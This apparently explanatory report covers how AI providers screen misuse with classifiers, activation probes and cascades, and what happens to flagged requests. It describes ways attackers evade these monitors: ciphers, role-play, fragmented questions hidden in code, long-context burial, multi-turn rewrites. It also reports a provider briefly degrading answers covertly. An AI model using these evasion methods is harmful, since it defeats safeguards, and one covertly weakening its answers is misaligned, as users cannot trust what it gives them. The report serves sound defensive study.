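Because the rules are ordinary text, a provider can add a subject by describing it and generating new examples. Anthropic did this when it first used the classifiers in a commercial product, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, with rules that initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes three categories instead of two: prohibited uses, uses that may be permissible but are relevant to weapons, and clearly permissible uses. The middle category gives the classifier examples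 close to the boundary, where mistakes are most likely.

The same approach can repair a known weakness. When someone reports a jailbreak, a model writes many variations on it, and Anthropic trains a classifier on them. Anthropic aimed to do this within days or weeks, depending on the threat. It found that the training substantially reduced the success of similar attacks but helped less against different ones. Writing good rules can still be slow. In 2026, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its biology rules to allow more harmless uses.

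The classifiers cover only the subjects in their rules. Sharma and colleagues didn't train the chemical-weapons version to recognise plans for a bank robbery, so the model's refusal training had to block those. Anthropic also didn't design the system for Opus 4 to withhold single, widely available facts about its subject, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, or to stop jailbreaks that weren't universal.

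The disguises attackers use are harder to list than the subjects they ask about. Training the classifiers on more kinds of disguise generally helped them catch more attacks, and they also stopped most unfamiliar disguises in the automated tests. But the most successful methods in the public challenge included ciphers, role-play and swapping dangerous words for innocent ones. The input classifier's published template mentions all three, so the researchers had anticipated them, but attackers still found versions that the training examples had not prepared the classifiers to recognise.

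## Checking all traffic cheaply with probes and two-stage monitors

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every message with a second language model can double the cost of the service if that model is about as capable as the first. Smaller classifiers cost less, but Anthropic's first generation still added almost a quarter to the cost of running the model. In some OpenAI launches, automated safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing.

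Careful checks can also be slow. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists time and computing power as obstacles to running these policy-reading models on all content. OpenAI runs its internal version only on content that smaller classifiers select, and sometimes runs it in the background so that users don't have to wait for the result.

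Most people ask chat models about things like recipes, essays and spreadsheets, where a careful check finds nothing. Providers therefore use a cascade, in which a check that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more.

### What a cascade saves and what it misses

Suppose the cheap check costs *c*₁ per message, the costly one costs *c*₂, and the cheap check escalates a share *p* of all messages. The expected cost per message is:

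*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

If the large classifier costs 1 cent per message, the small one costs 0.05 cents, and the small one passes 6% of messages to the large one, the average cost per message is 0.05 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.11 cents. Checking a million messages then costs $1,100, instead of $10,000 with the large classifier alone.

This saving reduces recall somewhat, because the large classifier checks only the messages that the small one escalates. If the first stage escalates a share *r*₁ of harmful messages and the second catches a share *r*₂ of those it receives, overall recall is *r*₁ × *r*₂, which cannot exceed the lower of the two. With 95% at the first stage and 90% at the second, the cascade catches 85.5% of harmful messages.

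The second figure has to be measured on escalated messages. Suppose instead that the large classifier reads all 100 harmful messages and catches 90, and that the ten it misses include all five that the small classifier misses. The cascade then catches 90, because the large classifier would have missed those five anyway. Multiplying the two recall figures would understate the cascade's recall.

False positive rates multiply in the same way. If the small classifier escalates 6% of legitimate messages and the large one wrongly blocks 1% of those, the overall false positive rate is only 0.06%. A provider can therefore let the first stage raise many false alarms. Lowering the first threshold so that *r*₁ rises to 99% and *p* to 15% raises overall recall to 89.1% and the cost to 0.20 cents, provided the second stage performs as before. The main drawback is the extra computing, since the effect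 on refusals is much smaller.

### Scoring a model's internal activity

The cheapest first stage reuses work that the chat model has already done. For each token, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. The simplest activation probe, a linear probe, multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w_d* *x_d* + *b*

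The *x* values are the activations, the *w* values are the weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1. In a toy example with activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8, 0.3 and 1, and a constant of −1, *z* = 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.8 and the score is about 0.69. Real probes use thousands of activations or more.

To train a probe, researchers run labelled exchanges through the chat model and adjust the probe's weights until harmful exchanges score high and harmless ones score low, leaving the chat model unchanged. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, describes the successor to Anthropic's first classifiers. They needed only about a quarter of their training exchanges to train the probe, and adding more didn't improve it.

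As with Anthropic's earlier output classifier, each label covers a whole text while the probe gives a score at every token. Imagine two conversations that open with the same question about laboratory safety, after which one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, although the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each position *t* by how harmful the probe judges the text to be there:

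*w_t* = exp(*z̄_t*/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄_s*/τ)

The sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange, and τ, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. If an exchange had only two positions, scoring −3 and 2, the second would get more than 99% of the weight. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of an exchange that later turns harmful, but heavily penalises a confident alarm in an exchange that stays harmless.

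The bar over *z* stands for an average over the last 16 tokens, which keeps one odd word from setting off the alarm. In live use, the researchers replace this with a running average, which requires storing only one number. Weighting and averaging each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and the two together worked best. Reading every layer of the model also helped. A probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, while probes on fewer layers let through more.

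Probes add very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Unlike a text classifier, though, each probe works with only one model.

### What a probe adds to a text classifier

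Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers of different sizes, using about 7,000 attack exchanges from people whose attempts were not in the training data. They set each system to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and nearly as many as the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests, which the equal refusal rates on everyday chats partly hide.

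Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the two text classifiers' scores, which takes more compute. The two text classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly than the probe and the larger classifier did, so they more often made the same mistakes.

It is less clear why the probe's mistakes differ. One plausible explanation is that a disguise changes the text a classifier reads, but the chat model still can't answer usefully without identifying what the user wants, and its activations may reflect that. The correlations alone don't establish this explanation.

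### Why Anthropic stopped judging answers alone

Anthropic's first-generation system checked prompts and answers separately, which attackers exploited by using innocent names for chemicals. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second attack, which splits a harmful question into fragments and scatters them through a harmless text, such as a computer program. The model then reassembles the question and answers it, if necessary in a format that hides the content. The input classifier has only scattered fragments to judge, and the output classifier lacks the instructions that explain the format.

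These tricks make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the science questions in GPQA Diamond without any disguise, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined fragments with disguised output. That loss would matter to someone who needs reliable instructions. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

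The remedy was an exchange classifier, which first judges the prompt, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces them. A coded answer is easier to recognise when the classifier also has the passage that set up the code. Fragments are easier to detect too, because the model often starts its reply by reassembling them. Cunningham and colleagues didn't have to train a new classifier, because their existing input classifier worked when they gave it the whole exchange.

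However, the exchange classifier raised the cost by 50%, because it used a Haiku-sized model for everything, while the first generation had checked answers with a smaller one. The next two versions were designed to reduce this cost. One put a smaller text classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The other, which Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade, used a probe as the first stage.

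In the production-grade version, the probe scores all exchanges during generation. When its score passes a threshold, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. The classifier's evidence against harm slightly outweighs the probe's evidence for it. The probe's score is therefore used twice, first to decide whether the exchange needs a closer look and then to help make the final decision.

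The table compares the four systems. An attack is serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The thirteen attacks against the first generation met this same standard.

| System | Cost, first generation = 100 | Serious attacks found | Attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
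| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

### The 40-fold saving and the 0.05% refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold cut in compute, measured against their own exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. Compared with the first generation, the cut is about 29-fold, which is still a large saving.

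The cost formula accounts for much of this saving. In the version with two text classifiers, the first cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage makes up about 77% of that total, as the researchers report. A probe costs almost nothing and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so using one as the first stage reduces the total to about 0.055, or one-eighth of 0.43, which also matches their figure. They attribute part of the overall saving, a threefold cut, to the updated second-stage classifier by itself rather than to the cascade.

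The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, in which the new system scored real traffic without acting on the results. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this rate with the 0.38% in the original study of the first-generation system. But their own rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the new rate is about a third lower than that. The two intermediate versions refused fewer queries than the final one.

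Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate would be slightly lower than 0.05%. But that figure is an average over all users, and as with the first generation, people who work in chemistry or biology are probably refused far more often.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade version and made about 198,000 attempts, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one serious attack, which took 30 hours to develop. Nobody found a technique that made the model answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

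A single success is too few to establish a rate. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by luck. The three newer systems together had 8 serious attacks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 at the old rate, a difference that is harder to attribute to luck. The comparison is still rough because attempts by the same person aren't independent, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the rules along the way, replacing four of the eight questions and giving participants sample questions with their grading criteria.

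The bounty programme also didn't include every kind of attacker. Its participants found no universal jailbreak for the version with two text classifiers that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort. A clean result from 1,700 hours of paid testing is therefore better evidence of resistance to skilled individuals than to well-equipped teams.

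### OpenAI's topical classifier and safety reasoner

OpenAI runs a two-stage monitor on all conversations with its GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna. The first stage is a fast topical classifier that checks only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, the safety reasoner, compares the answer with a detailed list of threats and blocks answers in high-risk categories. Some of these categories cover content that the chat model isn't trained to refuse, such as developing chains of exploits or troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, both of which can be legitimate work.

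Anthropic's first stage screens for harmful exchanges, whereas OpenAI's screens for a subject. If a student asks how vaccines train the immune system, Anthropic's probe should give the question a low score and not escalate it, but OpenAI's topical classifier should escalate it because it is about biology. The share *p* in the cost formula therefore depends on what a service's customers do. A company that sells software to laboratories would send far more of its traffic to the safety reasoner than one that helps people write cover letters.

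Screening by topic helps against simple lies. A user who says "This is my own server" may persuade a model that an attack is authorised, but the conversation is still about computer security, so the topical classifier will pass it to the safety reasoner. A disguise that changes the apparent subject is more dangerous. If a conversation about a toxin passes for one about cooking, the classifier may not pass it to the reasoner, which is the more capable model.

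For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added topical classifiers that use the chat model's activations and kept an updated version of the older classifiers. A message goes to the safety reasoner if either kind flags it. The new kind adds less the more often it misses the same messages as the older kind. Luna has only the older kind.

Sol and Terra also have the activation classifiers that pause an answer partway through. OpenAI reserves these for higher-risk uses and sends concerning conversations to the safety reasoner. This is also a cascade, but the user may notice a short delay. Pausing limits how much harmful text reaches the user while the slower check runs, and a false alarm only delays the answer instead of blocking it.

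### What the recall figures measure

OpenAI tested this monitor on deliberately difficult cases and measured an overall recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. It used borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, cases from its investigations team, and synthetic examples of behaviour it hadn't observed in use. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples, along with OpenAI staff.

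Recall on everyday misuse could be higher, because the test cases were unusually hard. The chat model may also refuse a request that the monitor misses, so 80.6% recall doesn't mean that a fifth of hacking attempts succeed. But the test set is fixed and doesn't cover adaptive attacks. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards.

The figures describe the two stages together. If the overall recall of 80.6% on cybersecurity cases is the product of the two stages' recall, each stage caught at least 80.6% of the cases that reached it, or about 90% if both did equally well. Anyone trying to improve the monitor would need to know which stage was missing cases, because a topical classifier that overlooks disguised requests needs different training from a safety reasoner that misjudges them.

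OpenAI's monitor results for GPT-5.6 also include no false positive rate, so they don't show how much legitimate work the company blocked to reach this recall.

During OpenAI's early preparations for models that could help experts create new biological threats, red-teamers attempted six tasks based on such scenarios. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. This is close to the overall biology result, but OpenAI was also using these prompts to improve its coverage.

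OpenAI kept both the two-stage design and the activation classifiers for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The main change to misuse monitoring is that the monitor now takes in more context for accounts OpenAI considers high-risk, so it has a better chance of catching a project that someone has spread over several conversations. According to OpenAI's account of the preparations, much of the other new work on misuse went into the chat model's own refusals.

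Astra also has a new monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and actions while the model works. It is meant to catch the model doing something the user didn't ask for, such as deleting data, so it isn't primarily a defence against jailbreaks. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed later that month, have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

### Google's probes and unfamiliar prompts

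A probe is trained on examples and can fail badly on prompts that don't resemble them. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem using probes trained to detect hacking requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose hacking because harmful requests closely resemble security work and ordinary programming. The probes were applied only to prompts, not answers.

The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in very long ones. They made these attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or among whole codebases. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, several times the length of a long novel.

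| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

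The linear probe failed because it averages its token scores over the whole prompt. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them harmless code, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe misses the request. Attention probes learn which tokens deserve more weight, but the small weights on so many harmless tokens still add up.

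Using only the highest-scoring tokens has the opposite fault. Among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, a few are likely to score high for no good reason, and a probe of this kind flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design for further tests that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This reduces the influence of a single stray token, but a short attack can still fill a window. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations don't fit in the training chips' memory.

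Prompts could differ from the training examples in ways other than length. When the researchers applied publicly known jailbreaks to harmful requests, the averaging linear probe missed 70.5% of the attacks and the selected probe missed 2.4%. The selected probe still missed 26.3% of attacks that built up over several turns, even though its training had included such conversations, and 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 13.5% of the multi-turn attacks and 20.7% of the story attacks. This larger model handled meaning that depends on context better than the probe did, but it did worse on the known jailbreaks.

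Kramár and colleagues also tried a linear probe with a running average, which Anthropic researchers had proposed. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A probe that does well on one kind of prompt can therefore do badly on another. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ may not have the same problem, because Anthropic trained it differently and on another subject.

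### When the probe is unsure

Since the probe and the larger model have different weaknesses, Kramár and colleagues combined them in a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The product rule for recall doesn't apply here, because the probe can catch an attack on its own.

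The cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Because the probe costs almost nothing to run, the cost formula implies that only about 2% of prompts went to the larger model. Sending more prompts to the larger model reduced the error up to a point. Beyond that, the error rose again because the larger model's verdict replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable.

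The error in this comparison is a weighted average over all the test sets. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary, unrelated prompts ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and providers want to avoid blocking ordinary users. A provider more worried about missed attacks might rank the systems differently. The margins of error were also wide, so the saving is much better established than the small gain in accuracy.

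Google has since put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that decision. They don't report how many attacks the deployed probes catch or how many legitimate requests they flag. They acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Published figures don't show which company's monitor works best, because each company reports different measurements. Anthropic's paper gives a refusal rate on real traffic and the results of long attacks by people, but for weapons, not hacking. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 include recall on hard cases in biology and cybersecurity, but not false positives. Google's study gives both false positives and false negatives in detail, but only for hacking prompts in a test set.

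## What happens after a request is flagged

When a monitor flags a request, the provider can do something other than refuse it outright, and its choice depends mainly on the subject of the request and the account's past activity.

| Response | When providers use it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The request or answer breaks the provider's rules | No answer |
| Stopping midway | The answer starts to look harmful as the model writes it | A fragment, sometimes continued by another model |
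| Fallback | The stronger model could do much more harm on this subject than a weaker one | An answer from the weaker model |
| Stricter refusal boundary | The account looks risky | The same model, which now refuses more |
| Suspension | The account keeps triggering flags | No access for a time, or a ban |
| Later review | Activity on the account passes a risk threshold | Nothing at first, then possibly a warning or a restriction |

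*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) reports that software built on Claude receives the same "refusal" marker whether the chat model or a classifier declined the request, but that a classifier's block usually also includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio".

An answer that stops midway is harder for software to handle, because the user may already have part of it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial answer. But if the developer has set up a fallback model and the text is already streaming to the user, the fallback model continues from where the first model stopped.

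OpenAI can also hold back the whole answer while it runs a check. If the answer fails the check, the user sees none of it. OpenAI describes this to developers as an early, mild step against a user who may be breaking its rules.

### Where Claude Fable sends flagged requests

Anthropic's classifiers check every request to its three Fable models (5, 5.1 and 5.2 as of December 2026), including material the user didn't type. This material can include the assistant's memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If an administrator asks Fable why a server crashed and attaches logs that contain an intruder's attack code, the request may trigger a block even though the administrator wrote nothing suspicious.

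Where a flagged request is sent depends on its subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar arrangement for the company's Opus models, which rank below Fable.

| Flagged subject | From Fable | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking techniques | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
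| Some work on building advanced language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic sends Fable's flagged biology requests to Opus 5 because that model knows less biology and so can't help a malicious user as much. Flagged hacking requests go to the older Opus 4.8, because Opus 5's own classifiers would send them there anyway.

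When a request is flagged as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, no fallback model answers it. Anthropic classes these attempts as distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block them too, so passing the request to either model would achieve little. Developers can trigger this block by accident, for instance with a template that tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before it answers. An ordinary question such as "why did you do that?" doesn't trigger it.

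In Anthropic's apps, fallback is on by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The flagged text is still in the conversation and may cause another fallback, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before switching back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can reword the message or send it to a weaker model.

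Developers who use Claude through its programming interface (API) have to set up fallback to the weaker model, Opus, or their software receives a refusal. After a conversation falls back, Anthropic sends its later turns to Opus for about an hour, since Fable would probably decline them too. This saves money and time, but harmless follow-up questions also go to the weaker model. Bricken and colleagues note that when several agents work on one job, only the agent whose request was refused moves to Opus.

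Falling back to a weaker model makes a false positive less disruptive, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. It limits misuse only if the weaker model can't give dangerous help or refuses to. The Opus models have their own safeguards, which may block a request again after it falls back to them.

### Why Anthropic charges for some refusals

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it didn't charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before the model produced any output. It now charges for these requests in three categories: biology, the development of advanced language models, and attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic says this is to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards "at scale".

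An attacker looking for a weakness may send thousands of variations on a prompt, which would cost them nothing if refusals were free. If each prompt has 2,000 tokens and the provider charges a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, each refusal costs 2 cents. At that price, early refusals of all the roughly 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's probe-based classifiers would have cost about $4,000, which might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. Attacks that bury a request in a long document would cost more, because the charge is proportional to the prompt's length.

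When a provider charges for refused requests, honest users also pay if a classifier refuses their requests by mistake. Anthropic therefore charges for early refusals only in the categories where it measures the fewest false positives. Early refusals in cybersecurity remain free, so attackers can also probe that boundary without paying for them. The volume of probing is still limited because every refused request counts towards the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much traffic a customer can send in a given period.

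The reported false positive rate in biology is low, yet Anthropic advises professional biologists against using Fable because so many of their requests will fall back. These statements could both be true if few users ask about biology, or if Anthropic's count of false positives excludes dual-use requests that it meant to block.

If a classifier stops an answer midway, Anthropic charges for the prompt and the text produced up to that point, whatever the category. After a fallback, it charges separately for the Opus answer. Changing models would normally add another cost, because a service stores a processed copy of a long conversation and the new model can't reuse the old model's copy. At Fable 5's launch, a conversation that cost $1 to read at the basic rate would have cost $1.25 or $2 to process and store again. Anthropic reduced this to 10 cents with a credit, and it still offers one for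 most models.

### When a flag follows the account

A provider can judge each request separately or let earlier requests affect how it treats later ones. OpenAI has used both approaches. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as the company's first launch with the safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI applied them as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

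OpenAI's classifiers looked for suspicious hacking activity on GPT-5.3-Codex and rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less skilled at hacking. Users of affected accounts could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a verified access programme, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Some developers objected, and one user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* accused the company of locking people out through "false triggers about cybersecurity". OpenAI acknowledged that verification wouldn't suit everyone and planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases.

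Moving from account-level to request-level checks would help a programmer whose work occasionally resembles hacking. If a request-level check wrongly flags one request, the programmer's next question, about a spreadsheet, still goes to the usual model, whereas an account-level check can affect that question too. But a check that ignores the account's history can miss a user who splits an attack into harmless-looking requests.

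OpenAI kept account-level checks. When it introduced GPT-5.6, it told users that a high volume of risky biology or cybersecurity requests could lead to extra checks on all of an account's requests, whatever their subject. The checks applied to two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and were to cover both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, so activity in one could slow down the other. They were temporary, but new risky activity could extend them. An affected user could wait or retry with Luna, the faster and less capable third model. OpenAI promised not to switch users to Luna without telling them.

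A later version of the help page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer explains the account-level trigger. OpenAI may still use the trigger, and the company relied more heavily on account history for its next major model.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply two refusal boundaries. For high-risk accounts, the model applies the stricter one and refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that the standard one allows. Unlike rerouting to a weaker model, this lets high-risk users keep using Astra for everything else.

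This boundary depends on rating accounts correctly, as does the extra context from other conversations that OpenAI's monitors use for high-risk accounts. A professional security tester may make the same series of requests as an intruder, and OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for dual-use work. Before the launch, OpenAI warned that its checks might also interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

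After reviewing an account, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for verified access, or restrict the model's biology or hacking abilities. It suspends or bans accounts only in the most concerning cases. Anthropic also uses account history, and lists "account trust signals" among the things it considers when trying to block fewer legitimate requests on Opus 5 and 5.5.

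Suspensions can affect many people when a company builds a product on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for the whole organisation if suspicious hacking activity passes a threshold. If the company labels each end user's traffic with an identifier, OpenAI can instead cut off only that user, after human review and warnings. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal for access before the seven-day period ends. The rules for biology and chemistry are harsher in one respect, because OpenAI blocks a user's identifier from its models after a high-confidence violation and tells developers that it currently has no way to unblock one.

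OpenAI has agreed not to retain some business customers' data. For these customers, it adds blocks on individual suspicious requests, probably because it can't read their conversations later. These blocks can interrupt an answer midway.

### Telling users or hiding the safeguard

A visible block helps both honest users and attackers work out what triggered it. Suppose a prompt has 16 sentences and one of them triggers the classifier. Anyone can find that sentence in four attempts by testing half of the remaining candidates each time. An honest user can then delete a misleading phrase or report a false positive, while an attacker can disguise the phrase. The search is rarely this simple because real classifiers consider the whole context, but each visible decision still gives an attacker some information about what the classifier blocks.

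Hiding a safeguard keeps users from learning that it flagged their request. Anthropic tried this when it released Fable 5. Its safeguards for hacking and biology were visible, but a paragraph in the 319-page system card described hidden ones for requests about developing advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which gives training infrastructure and AI chip design as examples. When Anthropic's system detected such a request, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful and didn't tell the user.

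Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The backlash began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, objected to losing access to a leading model for his work "in an under the table fashion".

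The critics' objection stands even though only a small share of traffic is affected. A researcher who uses Fable's code in an experiment that fails can't tell whether the idea was bad, the model made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Researchers Anthropic never flagged face the same doubt, because they can't know their requests weren't flagged.

Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, a day after the release. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. It could target hidden ones more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called its decision to hide the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said that flagged requests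 would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as hacking and biology requests already did, and that the API would give a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself, defending it on commercial and national security grounds. Its terms forbid using Claude to build competing models. It also told Fortune that it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). This only partly satisfied critics who had objected to both the restriction and the secrecy. Willison welcomed the visibility but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusal entirely.

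Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version. By September, it listed this category among those with the fewest false positives, and it now charges for early refusals in that category. This suggests that the trade-off between secrecy and precision was partly temporary, although Anthropic is assessing its own classifiers and hasn't published their false-positive rates.

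Users can be unaware that a request was rerouted even when the provider intends to tell them. When OpenAI began rerouting requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex, API logs showed which model had answered, but the only Codex app that displayed a notice was a test version of the command-line tool. OpenAI planned to add notices to the other apps within days. Anthropic's API reports every fallback to the developer, but people using the developer's product may not learn of it unless the developer tells them.

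Account-level measures can also be hard for users to recognise. OpenAI describes Astra's stricter boundary without mentioning any notice to affected users. They would see the refusal, but might not know that Astra would have answered the same question from another account.

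## Why attackers who adapt get past the filters

A filter that stops nearly every copied prompt can still fail against an attacker who adapts. This has several causes, and providers have at least a partial remedy for each.

### One success is enough

A provider has to recognise every wording of a prohibited request, in every language and disguise. An attacker needs only one wording that gets through. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

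1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a filter stops 199 of every 200 attempts, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 has a 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%, chance of getting past it at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the danger. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured the effect of repeated attempts on two small open-weight models. They first sent one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful requests. Then another language model made up to ten attempts at each request, rewriting the prompt after every failure.

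They did this with and without a layered defence. The defence tells the model to treat the user's message as data, reminds it of its safety rules, and has it review its own answer in a separate context before the user sees anything. The last column below comes from applying the formula to the first column of results, with *n* = 10.

| Model and defence | One fixed prompt | Up to ten attempts | Formula's prediction |
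|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 34% |

The formula overestimates successes in every row, probably because some requests are much harder to get through than others. If a request has almost no chance of getting through, ten attempts barely improve its odds. Even so, ten attempts raised the success rate against the layered defence on Qwen from about one in ten to nearly half.

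Most of this increase came from repeated attempts rather than from studying the refusals. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, the attacking model got past the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it learned only that it had failed. With no defence, it succeeded on 72 and 70 respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so making refusals less informative would probably not help much.

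Limiting the number of attempts could help more. If a provider suspended every account after ten failed attempts, and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success (*p* = 0.5%), an attacker would have about a 5% chance per account. They would need about 20 accounts on average for one success, which would be a small expense for a criminal group, though a nuisance for a hobbyist. A limit this low would also suspend honest users whose requests the filter repeatedly blocks by mistake.

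### Fifty turns and one universal jailbreak

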